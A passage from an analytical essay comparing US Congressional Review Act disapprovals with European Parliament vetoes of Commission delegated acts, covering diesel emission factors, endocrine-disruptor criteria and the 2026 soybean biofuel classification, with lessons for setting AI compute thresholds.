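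Senators disagreed about the likely consequences. *How Republicans supercharged a Clinton rule-busting law* (Brugger, 2026) quotes the Democrat Sheldon Whitehouse as saying that "every executive action ever taken can now be considered a rule". The Republican Shelley Moore Capito expected similar cases to be "very, very rare". California sued over the EPA's decision to submit the waivers, but as of February 2026 Brugger thought the courts were unlikely to restore them.

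Republicans called the waivers a "radical EV mandate", objecting to the policy goal rather than to any estimate of emissions. They left intact the EPA's general power under the Clean Air Act to grant waivers, but the ban on reissue may prevent the agency from granting similar ones.

The episode matters for AI because some proposals would have an agency approve individual training runs. Officials might assume that permission for one developer is a decision of particular applicability, which the CRA doesn't cover. After 2025 they can't rely on that, since a majority in Congress could treat the permit as a rule and cancel it, even if Congress's own advisers disagreed.

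### Old land plans and a mining ban

The other six of the nine cases were Bureau of Land Management plans, which set out where mining, drilling, grazing and other uses may take place on federal land. The Bureau had not sent such plans to Congress as rules. In 2017, at the request of Alaska's delegation, the GAO found that one such plan counted as a rule, but Congress chose not to cancel it.

Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota used the same route in 2025. Cramer writes in *The Congressional Review Act* that a new plan for his state closed nearly 99 per cent of federal coal acreage and 44 per cent of oil and gas acreage to future development. In February he and his colleagues asked the GAO whether the plan was a rule, and in June the GAO concluded that it was. They placed the opinion in the Congressional Record, and the review period began as though the agency had just submitted the plan.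 The House voted 215 to 211 to cancel the plan in September, and the Senate voted 50 to 45 to do the same in October.

The Federal Land Policy and Management Act requires the Bureau to manage land for multiple uses, and Cramer argued that only Congress could close so much of it permanently. North Dakota had already challenged the plan in federal court, but the resolution cancelled it before a judge decided whether it was lawful.

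The oldest of the six plans dated from 2022. Jones and Revesz see no obvious limit on how far back Congress could go before 1996, when it passed the CRA, because the review period for an unsubmitted rule never starts and so cannot expire. Under the CRA, a rule also cannot take effect until the agency submits it. They warn that if land plans are rules, many of the plans still in use may never have taken effect, and companies hold oil and gas leases that depend on them.

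Cramer replies that cancelling one plan does not invalidate the rest, and the resolutions themselves do not. But the danger comes from the GAO's reasoning that such plans are rules, which also applies to plans nobody in Congress wants to cancel. It is uncertain whether courts will accept this argument against existing leases.

In 2026 Congress went further and took up a mining ban in Minnesota's Superior National Forest, near the Boundary Waters wilderness. The Biden administration had imposed the ban more than three years earlier by public land order, a type of decision that agencies do not usually send to Congress. Brugger reported in February that Representative Jared Huffman, a Democrat, had complained that the resolution to cancel the ban was moving forward before the GAO had ruled on the order. Its sponsor, Representative Pete Stauber, answered that no GAO ruling was necessary. The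 GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Continued Evolution of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) reports that both chambers had voted for the resolution by 22 April. The Center expected Trump to sign it. The Center also lists the order among decisions that a GAO opinion had opened to review, so the GAO may have ruled in the meantime.

Also in April, the GAO recommended that Congress consider amending the CRA to specify when it has "received" a rule. Agencies often don't know when the review period has started, because the Act does not define receipt and Congress does not consistently confirm it. The Center thought an amendment was unlikely and advised agencies to notify Congress of guidance, land orders and similar decisions when they issue them, so that the review period can begin and end.

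That is good advice for any agency that sets a compute limit, because later guidance on how to count fine-tuning operations could decide whether a model falls above or below the limit.

### Weaponisation or restored authority

Jones and Revesz argue that Congress broke its own law when it cancelled the waivers, and that it treated the GAO inconsistently. Republicans relied on the GAO when it found that land plans were rules, but ignored it when it found that the waivers were not. The charge of inconsistency is hard to answer, because the GAO's findings can't limit the Act's reach if Congress follows only those that widen it.

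They also object that the process is fast and all-or-nothing, which leaves Congress little chance to improve a rule. Of the 22 cancelled actions, 18 concerned the environment. A rule's subject therefore seems to have mattered much more than the quality of the analysis behind it, although an administration's late rules are not a random sample.

According to Jones and Revesz, Congress cancelled only two of the more than 100 major rules that agencies issued during the lookback period and that were not subject to consent decrees. It left in place limits on lead dust in homes and a requirement to replace lead water pipes. Jones and Revesz give much of the credit to the White House office that reviews regulations, which considered the risk of disapproval before letting a late rule go ahead. The office had also pushed for the most important rules to be issued early in 2024. Revesz ran the office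 at the time, so he is assessing his own work, but the pattern fits the incentives that the lookback period creates.

Agencies cannot always choose when to finish a rule. In five of the 13 ordinary cases, courts had ordered the agency to finish the rule by a deadline after advocacy groups sued. Three of the five were Energy Department rules. Congress then cancelled all five, and the ban on reissue now hampers any replacement.

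Cramer, by contrast, argues that Congress spent decades passing vague statutes and letting agencies decide what they meant, and that the CRA is how it takes responsibility again. He says agencies may treat members' silence as approval. He rejects the complaint that the new uses are improper, because he thinks a decision that binds a whole state for 20 years should come before elected representatives, whatever the agency calls it.

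He is right that an agency shouldn't be able to avoid review by calling a binding decision a plan. His argument is weaker as a defence of how Congress used the power. If the aim is to keep agencies within the law, one would expect Congress to check the legality of rules no matter who issued them, but all 22 resolutions of 2025 cancelled actions of the previous administration, which belonged to the other party. Brugger reported in February 2026 that Democrats had been forcing votes on Trump's rules but hadn't won any. If Democrats win a majority in the November midterm elections, they could send Trump resolutions against his own agencies' rules, though he would probably veto them.

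Cramer himself thinks the CRA is not enough, because it gives Congress time to deal with only a few rules. He favours the REINS Act, a bill that members have introduced in every Congress for 15 years. It would replace the veto procedure with an approval procedure for major rules. A compute limit that counted as major would then need majority votes in the House and the Senate each time the experts revised it.

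## European Parliament and Council objections, and the votes on diesel limits and hormone-disrupting chemicals

Either of the European Union's two legislative bodies can block a rule made by the European Commission, the EU's executive, without the other's agreement or a president's signature. The US Supreme Court struck down this kind of check in *Chadha*. The two bodies are the European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, which consists of ministers from the national governments.

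An objection in Parliament needs the votes of more than half of all its members, however many attend. This makes the EU's check weaker than it first appears, although a one-chamber veto looks much stronger than the Congressional Review Act.

### How a delegated act takes effect

Article 290 of the EU treaty (European Union, 2016) allows a law to give the Commission power to supplement or amend "certain non-essential elements" of that law. The measures the Commission adopts under this power are called delegated acts. Parliament and the Council normally pass the original law together, and it must explicitly define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power.

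Only the legislature can decide the essential elements of a subject. The treaty does not define them, but they are roughly a law's political choices, as opposed to its technical detail. This distinction is hard to apply to numerical limits. A pollution limit may be essential while the method of measuring it is not, yet a lenient method can allow as much pollution as a higher limit would.

Parliament took the position in 2010 that a delegation can last indefinitely because legislators can revoke it at any time, according to a summary on Parltrack, a site that follows EU legislation.

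After adopting a delegated act, the Commission notifies Parliament and the Council simultaneously, and they can then object within a period set by the enabling act. A clause from EU trade mark law, reproduced by the legal site IPPT, allows two months, and the AI Act allows three, with a possible extension. *Overriding the European Commission's rulemaking* (Kaeding, 2017) gives four months as the normal maximum. The delegated act has no effect during this period and enters into force only if neither body objects. In the US, by contrast, companies may have to obey a rule for months while Congress can still cancel it.

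Parliament now has 720 seats, so an objection needs 361 votes, and every abstention or absence helps the Commission. The Council needs a qualified majority, which depends on both the number of member states and their populations, so a few governments can't stop an act.

Neither Parliament nor the Council can amend a delegated act, but both can object for any reason. Parliament can explain in its resolution what is wrong and ask for a particular change, whereas Congress has to use a prescribed sentence to disapprove a rule. Article 290 doesn't ban the Commission from reissuing an act, so it can come back with a slightly different number a few months later, and legislators can object again.

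The enabling act can also let either body revoke the delegation. Under the trade mark clause, revocation takes effect the day after publication, unless the decision specifies a later date, and delegated acts already in force remain valid. Revocation is therefore a poor remedy for an outdated threshold, because it would leave the old number in place and take away the Commission's power to change it.

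### Implementing acts and the older veto

Parliament has a veto over delegated acts but not over implementing acts, which set uniform conditions for carrying out a law. Legislators control delegated acts after the Commission has adopted them, as van der Mei explains in *Delegation of Rulemaking Powers to the European Commission post-Lisbon*. Committees of national representatives provide the main supervision of implementing acts. Under the European Parliament's *Rule 115*, members can pass a resolution stating that a draft implementing act exceeds the Commission's powers or conflicts with EU law. They can ask the Commission to withdraw the draft, amend it or propose new legislation, but the Commission does not have to do so. Whether Parliament can stop a change to a threshold therefore depends on which kind of act the legislature chose in the enabling law.

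The regulatory procedure with scrutiny, which the EU created in 2006, combined features of both. A committee of national representatives first voted on the Commission's draft. Parliament and the Council could then each veto it, though Parliament again needed a majority of all its members. They could object only on the grounds that the Commission had exceeded its powers, that the draft was incompatible with the aim or content of the enabling act, or that it broke the EU principles that limit when and how far the Union should act. Article 290 replaced this procedure for new laws from December 2009, but it continued under many older ones.

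The disputes over diesel cars and hormone-disrupting pesticides both fell under the older procedure. Under it, Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) who simply thought a limit was too lax had to argue that it was unlawful, so the legal language of their resolutions is an imperfect guide to their reasons.

### Few vetoes, and two explanations

Parliament campaigned for years for a veto over the Commission's rules but then rarely used it. Kaeding and Stack counted 13 vetoes by Parliament between 2006 and 2016, less than 0.8 per cent of its files. Eight were under the older procedure and five were of delegated acts. The Council issued 14 vetoes, or 0.2 per cent of its cases, and all but two were under the older procedure. The two percentages must be based on different totals, since the numbers of vetoes are almost equal.

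Kaeding's later count covers only delegated acts, from December 2009 to April 2017. The Commission submitted 545, and MEPs considered motions to object to 33. Sixteen motions failed in committee and 11 in the full chamber, which left six vetoes. The vetoed acts concerned the definition of engineered nanomaterials, cadmium in lighting and displays, alcohol from agricultural products, baby food, retail investment products and a list of high-risk countries. The Council vetoed two acts, one on access to the secure service of the Galileo navigation satellites and one on a format for reporting research spending.

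Individual votes since then suggest that vetoes have remained possible but difficult. Parliament rejected a delegated act on the EU fisheries fund by 368 votes to 297, according to Parltrack. In November 2025 three groups on the left each tabled an objection to a new definition of prohibited weapons, and all three failed (European Parliament, *Objection pursuant to Rule 114(3)*, 2025). In 2026 Parliament vetoed a classification of soybeans.

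At least one objection has challenged a number on scientific grounds, namely the share of very small particles an ingredient must contain before its label has to say "nano". The Commission had chosen 50 per cent. According to the resolution, that figure lacked sound scientific support. Legislators who wanted a different number had support from the European Food Safety Authority, the EU's own expert body, which had recommended considering a lower figure for food, such as 10 per cent. Parltrack reports that Parliament objected but also lists the act as entering into force, so it is unclear whether the objection succeeded.

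One explanation for the small number of vetoes is that Parliament is poorly equipped to object. MEPs have little time and few staff, and most delegated acts are technical. An objection has to get through a committee and onto the agenda before its supporters can seek the 361 votes it needs. Kaeding notes that the deadline leaves hardly any time for outside research. No motion reached a committee vote for 512 of the 545 acts, although some of those acts were surely uncontroversial.

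The other explanation is that the Commission, which has no direct mandate from voters and dislikes public defeats, may change a draft to satisfy legislators before they object. Kaeding calls this latent control. He cites two draft objections, on animal testing and on seat belts for children in aircraft, that MEPs withdrew before a committee vote because the Commission had indicated it would make the changes in a later revision. He also says that the economic affairs committee discusses one or two delegated acts in public about once a month, and that its members press for changes while financial agencies are still working on the text.

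These examples show that latent control exists but not how common it is. Vetoes would be rare whether the Commission always gave way or Parliament never examined its measures, and much of the bargaining happens in private. Parliament vetoed delegated acts more often than the Council did, although Kaeding had expected the opposite because the Council can organise a veto more easily. He also found that legislators hardly vetoed more often once Article 290 let them object for any reason. This suggests that the legal grounds were never the main obstacle, and that the work of assembling a majority probably was.

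Anticipation would also have both benefits and drawbacks. Kaeding and Stack ask whether private bargaining makes the Commission more accountable or just gives interest groups an easier way to obtain concessions. Kaeding writes that it is usually the affected parties who inform the interested MEPs. For a compute limit, those parties would include the few companies that train the largest models, which would know far more about the next generation of training runs than any MEP.

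### The diesel limits of 2016

The diesel case is an unusually clear example of this bargaining. The EU's Euro 6 standard limits a diesel car's emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of harmful exhaust gases, to 80 milligrams per kilometre. The enabling act, a 2007 regulation, requires cars to meet the limit "in normal use". But approval tests took place in laboratories, and from 2012 tests by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, showed much higher emissions on the road. The public learned of the problem in 2015, when it emerged that Volkswagen had used software to cheat the laboratory tests.

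The Commission was already developing a road test in which a portable device measures a car's exhaust as it drives. Such devices are less accurate than laboratory equipment, so the Commission proposed to multiply the limit by a conformity factor. According to Wired-Gov's *Parliament decides not to veto car emissions test update* (2016), the factor would be 2.1 for new models from September 2017 and 1.5 from January 2020, with later dates for all new cars. With the limit at 80 milligrams per kilometre, a diesel car could therefore emit 168 milligrams per kilometre at first and 120 afterwards.

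The Commission justified the first factor partly by measurement error and partly by technical limits on how quickly manufacturers could clean up the diesel cars they were already producing. It presented the later factor of 1.5 as the margin for error. On that basis, 40 of the 88 extra milligrams allowed in the first stage covered measurement error, and the other 48 gave manufacturers more time. Experts can estimate measurement error on purely technical grounds, but deciding how much extra pollution to allow while manufacturers adapt requires weighing the cost to industry against the harm to people breathing the air.

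A committee of national experts approved the draft in October 2015. Parliament's environment committee then proposed a veto. According to the European Parliament's *Emissions from light passenger and commercial vehicles (Euro 6)*, the committee argued that the factors amounted to a blanket exemption from the limit and were incompatible with the 2007 regulation. It asked for a new draft by April 2016, with a factor reflecting only the measuring procedure's tolerances. It also noted that the European Environment Agency attributed 75,000 premature deaths in Europe to nitrogen dioxide, one of the NOx gases.

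On 3 February 2016 Parliament rejected the objection by 323 votes to 317, with 61 abstentions. The objection needed a majority of Parliament's 751 seats, or 376 votes, and fell 59 short. Winning more votes than its opponents would not have been enough. To pass, it would have needed the support of nearly all the members who abstained or many of those who voted against it.

In return, the Commission had by then promised a clause that would require it to review the factors and proposed a broader reform of how the EU approves cars. Giovanni La Via, who chaired the environment committee, welcomed the defeat of his own committee's objection. He said that road emissions were 400 to 500 per cent above the official limits and that the industry now had strict but sustainable deadlines.

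This is good evidence that a credible threat can win concessions without a veto, but the concessions didn't change either factor at the time. The Commission had created the road test in a separate regulation, adopted in March 2016, which did not contain the NOx limits. A veto of the limits would therefore have left the EU with a test that no car could fail for its NOx emissions until the Commission produced another draft. MEPs who considered 168 milligrams far too high could still reasonably have preferred it to no limit at all. The Joint Research Centre later found that cars approved under the road test emitted substantially less NOx than earlier models.

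### Two court rulings and a smaller margin

Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the limits in court. They wanted to keep polluting cars off their streets, and argued that EU law would prevent them from restricting a car that had passed the new test. In December 2018 the General Court, which hears such cases first, ruled in their favour. It held that the Commission had no power to alter the Euro 6 limit with a multiplier, because the limit was an essential element of the 2007 regulation (General Court of the European Union, *The General Court upholds the actions brought by the cities of Paris*, 2018). The judges added that even if technical constraints could justify some adjustment, one this large made it impossible to know whether a car met the standard.

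The General Court in effect accepted the environment committee's argument nearly three years after Parliament voted it down. It annulled the NOx limits but left the rest of the road test intact. To avoid a gap, it kept the annulled limits in force for a year after the appeal period ended or, if there was an appeal, after it was dismissed.

Germany, Hungary and the Commission appealed, and in January 2022 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, set the judgment aside. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice sets aside the judgment of the General Court* (2022) explains that the rules on approving cars did not prevent the cities from restricting traffic to protect the environment, so the limits were not of "direct concern" to them and they had no right to sue. The Court did not decide whether the Commission had exceeded its powers.

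Member states and EU institutions can sue without showing direct concern, but none of them had brought the case. Other potential challengers, such as people who breathe the exhaust, would probably have found it even harder than the cities to show that the limits directly changed their legal position. The treaty's protection for essential elements is weaker than it looks if only the institutions and governments that let the measure through can easily enforce it.

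In 2019, while the appeals were under way, the Commission proposed putting the conformity factors into the 2007 regulation. According to Parltrack, it wanted to keep 2.1 for the first stage and then use 1.43, the result of its earlier review of the original 1.5. Because this was ordinary legislation, MEPs could amend the number. The European Parliament's *Real Driving Emissions (RDE)* (2020) reports that they voted by 485 to 169 to cut the factor to 1.32 immediately and end it by 30 September 2022. Until then, the Commission would have had to lower it every year based on the Joint Research Centre's assessments. The Council was willing to accept some of Parliament's requests, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council willing to make concessions on conformity factor*, but the proposal never became law. The 2022 ruling probably made it unnecessary, since the limits were no longer about to lapse.

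The Commission eventually reduced the margin under its existing powers. Its *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/443* (2023) cites two Joint Research Centre reviews of the portable devices as the reason. The new NOx margin was 1.10, according to *Euro 6e* (2022) by the ICCT, a clean-transport research non-profit. The regulation also requires a car's final road result, calculated with an allowance for the margin, to stay within the Euro 6 limit itself.

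| Proposal or rule | Factor | Equivalent for an 80 mg/km limit |
|---|---|---|
| First stage, 2016 | 2.1 | 168 mg/km |
| Second stage, 2016 | 1.5 | 120 mg/km |
| After the Commission's first review | 1.43 | 114 mg/km |
| Parliament's position, 2020 (never law) | 1.32 | 106 mg/km |
| Commission regulation, 2023 | 1.10 | 88 mg/km |

The allowance for measurement error fell from 50 per cent to 10 per cent in seven years. Better devices may explain some of the fall, so it doesn't prove that the original estimate was wrong, but it does support the MEPs who thought in 2016 that the margin was generous. The review clause they accepted instead of a veto was slow to produce results. In *Why MEPs must withdraw dirty diesels' license to pollute*, the campaign group Transport & Environment complained that the Commission had told manufacturers to design for a factor close to 1 and then made only one small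 reduction.

The courts may never decide whether the Commission had the power to set the factors, because the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a compromise text for the later Euro 7 standard, would repeal the 2007 regulation.

A compute limit could weaken in the same way. Suppose an enabling act sets the limit at 10^25 operations but leaves the counting method to the Commission. Developers can only estimate the compute for a planned training run, so the Commission might reasonably allow for some error. If it chose a factor of 2.1, a developer could plan a run of up to 2.1 × 10^25 operations without exceeding the limit, even though the legislature never voted to raise it. Legislators who want to control the limit would therefore also need to watch the counting method.

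### The hormone-disruptor criteria of 2017

Endocrine disruptors interfere with hormones and can harm health as a result. Under the EU's pesticide regulation, an active substance can be approved only if regulators do not consider it to have endocrine-disrupting properties that may harm species other than the pest. The regulation left the Commission to set the criteria for identifying such substances. These criteria were a delegated threshold, though not a numerical one, because they determined which substances the regulation barred.

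The Commission missed its deadline at the end of 2013, and in December 2015 an EU court ruled the delay unlawful. Parliament could not use its veto against the delay because there was no draft to reject. The Commission presented its proposals in June 2016, and in July 2017 a committee of national experts approved a version with an exemption.

The exemption covered pesticides that work by disrupting the hormones of a pest, as long as the pest was not a vertebrate. Regulators would have had to ignore such a pesticide's effects on other organisms in the same phylum as the pest, such as the arthropods, which include insects, spiders and crustaceans. For a pesticide designed to disrupt the hormones of a beetle, they would have had to ignore evidence that it did the same to bees or shrimps, but not evidence about fish or birds.

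There is a practical case for the exception. A substance that attacks a beetle's hormones will often affect other arthropods too, so a strict test could ban the whole class, including pesticides that are fairly harmless to people. That is a reason to narrow the ban, but the legislature had not done so. According to the European Parliament's summary, the grounds for the veto motion were that the ban was an essential element of the pesticide regulation and that the Commission had exceeded its powers by creating an exception to it. Parliament's legal service reportedly agreed (Food Packaging Forum, *Environment MEPs object EDC criteria*, 2017).

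MEPs also criticised the science. A draft of the motion from the European Parliament (2017) stated that a substance's intended effect on a pest was no scientific reason to ignore its effects on other species. A bee's hormones respond the same way whether or not the manufacturer meant to harm it. The MEPs were surely right on this point, although regulators might still accept the harm for other reasons.

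The environment committee backed the motion with 36 of its 62 votes, and Agence Europe's *European Parliament environment committee objects to criteria helping to define endocrine disruptors* (2017) noted that it would need 376 in the full chamber. On 4 October 2017 it passed by 389 votes to 235, with 70 abstentions, as the European Parliament's *Identifying endocrine disruptors* reports. That was 13 votes more than it needed. The Council had decided in September not to object, but Parliament's objection alone was enough to stop the Commission from adopting the draft.

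According to Scholz, who wrote about the vote for Parliament's research service, the Commission reportedly responded that it had needed the exemption to win a qualified majority of member states. It may also have had scientific or practical arguments, but national governments had made the exemption a condition of their support, so the text that Parliament rejected was partly a political bargain.

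The pesticide industry's association had its own objections to the criteria, which it considered unworkable and bad for European farming, but it acknowledged that another long debate would do nothing to build trust. The interim criteria continued to apply during the debate, so the ban still had a test despite the veto.

The delay was fairly short. National representatives approved a new draft in December 2017, and neither Parliament nor the Council objected before the scrutiny period ended on 9 April 2018, according to the European Commission. The Commission adopted the criteria ten days later, and they applied from November 2018. Parliament had asked the Commission to delete the exemption, and the Commission presumably did, since Parliament did not block the new text.

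If so, the exemption was not as essential as the Commission had said. The governments that insisted on it in July formed a majority for a text without it in December. By then they knew that Parliament would reject any draft with the exemption and that keeping it would mean more years without final criteria, though their views on pesticides had probably not changed.

### Political choices in technical drafts

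MEPs made very similar legal arguments in both cases, accusing the Commission of using technical powers to weaken an essential part of a law. The General Court later accepted the argument against the diesel limits, although that objection had failed in Parliament, so the strength of the legal case can't explain why the pesticide objection received 72 more votes. The consequences of a veto are a more likely explanation. Rejecting the diesel limits would have left the road test without any, whereas rejecting the new pesticide criteria would leave the interim ones in force. In the diesel case, the Commission had also offered a review clause and wider reform, and La Via mentioned jobs as a reason to welcome the result. None of this is certain, because members may have had other motives.

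Both drafts contained more than expert estimates. The first diesel factor allowed for measurement error but also gave manufacturers time to build cleaner cars, and the pesticide exemption helped to win the votes of national governments. The exemption therefore looks more like politicisation than the veto that removed it does. The diesel factor is harder to classify, because some delay may have been unavoidable if manufacturers could not build cleaner cars in time.

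The older procedure also gave national governments leverage. The Commission sought a qualified majority for its draft in the expert committee, so a group of governments too small to pass anything could still demand concessions in return for its votes. Article 290 does not require that vote. A government that dislikes a delegated act has to find a qualified majority against it in the Council, which is much harder. The Commission may still make concessions to governments, but it can no longer justify an exemption as necessary to get a delegated act through the committee.

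## The European Parliament's 2026 veto of the soybean classification

In July 2026, MEPs vetoed a delegated act that would have classified soybeans, like palm oil, as a crop that expands too far into forests for biofuel made from it to count as renewable. Their reasons ranged from the starting year of a data set to the cost of animal feed. Because the veto fell under Article 290, they did not need the kind of legal argument they had used against the diesel and pesticide drafts.

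### Where the 10 per cent limit comes from

EU countries have targets for renewable energy, and biofuels count towards them. But growing crops for fuel can push food crops and cattle onto new land. If farmers clear forest or drain peat to make room, the carbon released can cancel the benefit of replacing fossil fuel. This is called indirect land-use change, or ILUC. Under the Renewable Energy Directive, the enabling act, fuels from crops with a high ILUC risk must stop counting towards the targets by 2030. Companies may still sell these fuels, but have much less reason to.

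The directive left the Commission to decide which crops are high-risk. Its 2019 delegated regulation sets two tests, and a crop is high-risk only if it meets both. The crop's area worldwide must have grown since 2008 by more than 1 per cent and more than 100,000 hectares a year on average. More than 10 per cent of that expansion must also have gone into carbon-rich land, according to this formula:

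share = (F + 2.6 × P) / PF

F is the percentage of the expansion that went into forest, and P is the percentage that went into peatland. Peatland counts for more because drained peat keeps releasing carbon for years. PF is a productivity factor, which is higher for crops that yield more energy per hectare. In 2019 the Commission's figures for palm oil were 45 per cent forest, 23 per cent peat and a factor of 2.5, which give a share of 41.9 per cent. Soybeans had 8 per cent forest, no peat and a factor of 1, so their share was 8 per cent.

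The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2019)142* (2019) derives the limit from the point at which biofuels stop saving emissions. Clearing a hectare releases the equivalent of 19.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year over 20 years. A hectare of a typical crop yields about 55 gigajoules of energy a year, so if the crop were grown entirely on cleared land, the clearing would release about 360 grams of carbon dioxide per megajoule. Replacing fossil fuel saves about 52 grams per megajoule. Dividing 52 by 360 gives 14 per cent, the share of expansion at which the savings disappear. The Commission then reduced this by about 30 per cent as a precaution, lowering the limit to 10 per cent.

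The 30 per cent deduction from the estimated 14 per cent reflects a choice about how much risk to accept. The European Commission's *Status of production expansion of relevant food and feed crops worldwide* (2026) gives a figure of 11 per cent based on newer data, which the Commission took as confirmation of the existing limit. But if the saving is still 52 grams, the new figure is about 11 per cent before any deduction, and deducting 30 per cent would have lowered the limit to less than 8 per cent. The Commission appears to have given up most of its safety margin without explaining why, and soybeans were close enough to the limit for this to matter.

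### From 8 to 14 per cent

The 8 per cent figure for soybeans was a rough estimate. The Commission combined regional studies and assumed a share of 2 per cent for countries outside Latin America. A separate estimate from satellite maps gave 4 per cent, but the Commission thought the regional studies were better at identifying which crop followed deforestation.

The Commission later hired a consortium led by the consultancy Guidehouse to update the data. Guidehouse's *High ILUC-risk fuels review* (2022) estimated that soybeans had expanded by 25.3 million hectares between 2008 and 2019, of which 2.4 million had been forest. That is 9.5 per cent, just below the limit. The Commission's 2026 report, which drew on the consortium's later work, covered 2014 to 2021 and put the share at 14.1 per cent. The delegated act of 10 April 2026 then changed the starting year in the rule from 2008 to 2014.

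The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 10.4.2026* (2026) justifies the new start year, 2014, by the need for a period long enough to even out chance fluctuations in annual data. This is a poor argument for 2014, because starting in 2008 gives a longer period.

Garcia, Nassar and Amaral (2026), in *Review of EU proposal to amend Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/807*, argued that the consultants had inflated the share by comparing soybean expansion since 2014 with deforestation since 2008. When they imitated this method with Brazilian data, they got 10.4 per cent, compared with 3.6 per cent when both periods began in 2014. All three work for ABIOVE, the association of Brazil's soybean processors, so they have an interest in a low figure.

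| Estimate | Period | Share of expansion into carbon-rich land |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, satellite maps (2019) | 2008–2015 | 4% |
| Commission, regional studies (2019) | since 2008 | 8% |
| Guidehouse (2022) | 2008–2019 | 9.5% |
| Commission (2026) | 2014–2021 | 14.1% |
| Garcia and colleagues, Brazil only (2026) | 2014–2021 | 3.6% to 5.5% |

It makes sense to look further back for deforestation than for planting, because farmers often clear a forest, graze cattle there for some years and only then plant soybeans. A study that covers only the year or two before planting will attribute the deforestation to cattle.

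But this delay also makes the result depend on the starting year. Suppose that farmers plant a million hectares of new soybean fields every year, that 14 per cent of this area is forest they cleared five years earlier, and that only clearing since January 2008 counts. With a 2014 start, the calculation covers fields planted from 2015 to 2021. All of the clearing for these fields counts, so the share is 14 per cent. With a 2008 start, the calculation covers fields planted from 2009 to 2021, but farmers cleared the forest for the 2009 to 2012 fields too early for it to count. Only nine of the 13 years then contribute, and the share falls to 9.7 per cent, even though farmers behaved the same way throughout.

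In this example the later start gives the more accurate answer, so the Commission may have had a better argument for 2014 than the one it made. It is uncertain how much of the actual increase this explains, because delays vary and the consultants also changed their maps. However, an annex to the Commission's 2019 report cited unpublished data showing that in the Cerrado, a Brazilian savannah region, the forest share of soybean expansion fell from 23 per cent in 2007–14 to 8 per cent in 2014–17.

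A body that lowered a compute limit to keep up with more efficient AI training would similarly have to choose which years to average, since that choice would affect the rate of progress it measured.

### The vote of 8 July

Opposition grew during the scrutiny period, which ended on 10 August. Members of the Parliament's agriculture committee criticised the draft on 1 June, according to Agence Europe's *Biofuels*, and the industry committee later backed a motion to object. The full Parliament's last chance to vote was at its July session.

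MEPs rejected the act by 388 votes to 248, with 24 abstentions. The objection needed 361 votes, so it passed with 27 to spare.

The European Parliament divided sharply between left and right in the roll-call vote. The centre-right European People's Party voted 159 to 14 for the objection, and the three groups to its right supported it by 174 to 0. The Greens and the Left opposed it by 88 to 0, and the Socialists by 94 to 27. Only the liberal Renew group was seriously split. Some unity is normal because members often follow colleagues who have studied a file, but a disagreement about the right starting year probably would not have divided Parliament this neatly.

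### Objections to the method

The European Parliament's *Objection to a delegated act* (2026) states that the share for soybeans would "most likely" stay below 10 per cent if the data started in 2008. Guidehouse's figure of 9.5 per cent supports this, but its data stop at 2019, and it is so close to the limit that two more years could change the outcome. Parliament asked the Commission to redo the calculation from 2008 and to leave soybeans off the list if the share was below 10 per cent. The request is reasonable even if 2014 turns out to be the better starting year.

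Parliament's complaint about double cropping is much weaker. Some farmers harvest two crops a year from the same field, and statistics on harvested area count that field twice. Parliament said that the Commission had ignored this and so overstated both the expansion of soybeans and the share of it on carbon-rich land. But the Commission explained in its report that it used planted area instead of harvested area for soybeans and maize in Brazil to avoid double counting. Overstating the total expansion would also normally make the share smaller, because the share is calculated by dividing by the total.

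Garcia and colleagues make a better argument from the same practice. A field that produces soybeans and then maize yields more energy, so they would raise the productivity factor for soybeans from 1 to 1.3. This change alone would lower the figure from 14.1 to 10.8 per cent, which is still above the limit.

MEPs also objected that the Commission had no evidence linking soybeans grown in the EU to deforestation. Donau Soja, an association that promotes European soybeans, calls for each region to be assessed separately in *EU move to phase out soybean-based biofuels threatens Europe’s protein security* (2026). But ILUC is indirect. If European soybean oil is used for fuel, food manufacturers who would have used it have to buy oil elsewhere, possibly from land that used to be forest. The Commission said it might examine regional approaches later. It also pointed to an exemption for producers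 who can show that their fuel comes from extra yields or unused land, but Donau Soja considers the paperwork unrealistic for most farms.

### Consistency with the rule and the trade ruling

Parliament also complained that the Commission had departed from the words "since 2008" in the existing rule. This was weak as a legal objection, because the Commission had written those words itself in its 2019 delegated regulation, the new act would have amended them, and the directive required the Commission to keep the criteria up to date. MEPs had a stronger objection to changing the measure and reclassifying a crop in one step, since this makes it look as though the Commission chose the measure for its result.

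The Commission also had to settle a trade dispute with Indonesia and Malaysia, the largest producers of palm oil, which had challenged the EU's rules at the World Trade Organization (WTO). By Parliament's account, a WTO panel ruled broadly in the EU's favour in January 2025, but faulted it for failing to update its data in time, for defects in the certification of low-risk fuels and for not notifying its measures properly. Parliament concluded that the ruling did not require a new starting year or the inclusion of soybeans.

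Dan Jørgensen, the energy commissioner, had warned MEPs in a letter that rejecting the act could expose the EU to retaliation, according to Biofuels International's *EU Parliament biofuels blunder could expose EU to billions a year* (2026). The magazine gave no calculation for the billions in its headline. Parliament's reading of the ruling and Jørgensen's warning can both be right, because the panel may not have cared whether soybeans were on the list, but it did object to the old data, which the veto kept in force.

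### Farmers, crushers and biodiesel

The resolution puts the cost of the classification at about €36 million for soybean farmers in the EU, €120 million for the companies that crush the beans and up to €1.3 billion for biodiesel producers. It cites no source for these figures. If they are right, biodiesel producers would bear almost 90 per cent of the loss, although the text discusses farming and animal feed far more.

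Crushing a soybean produces meal for animal feed and a smaller amount of oil. Parliament argued that if the oil lost its market in fuel, crushing in the EU would become less profitable, and farmers would have to replace up to 4.8 million tonnes of meal with imports. The EU grows only about 6 per cent of the soybeans it consumes, and the Commission wants to raise that share. UFOP's *European Parliament Rejects Commission Regulation by a Majority Vote*, a statement from German oilseed growers, notes that the Commission had presented a plan to promote protein crops the day before the vote.

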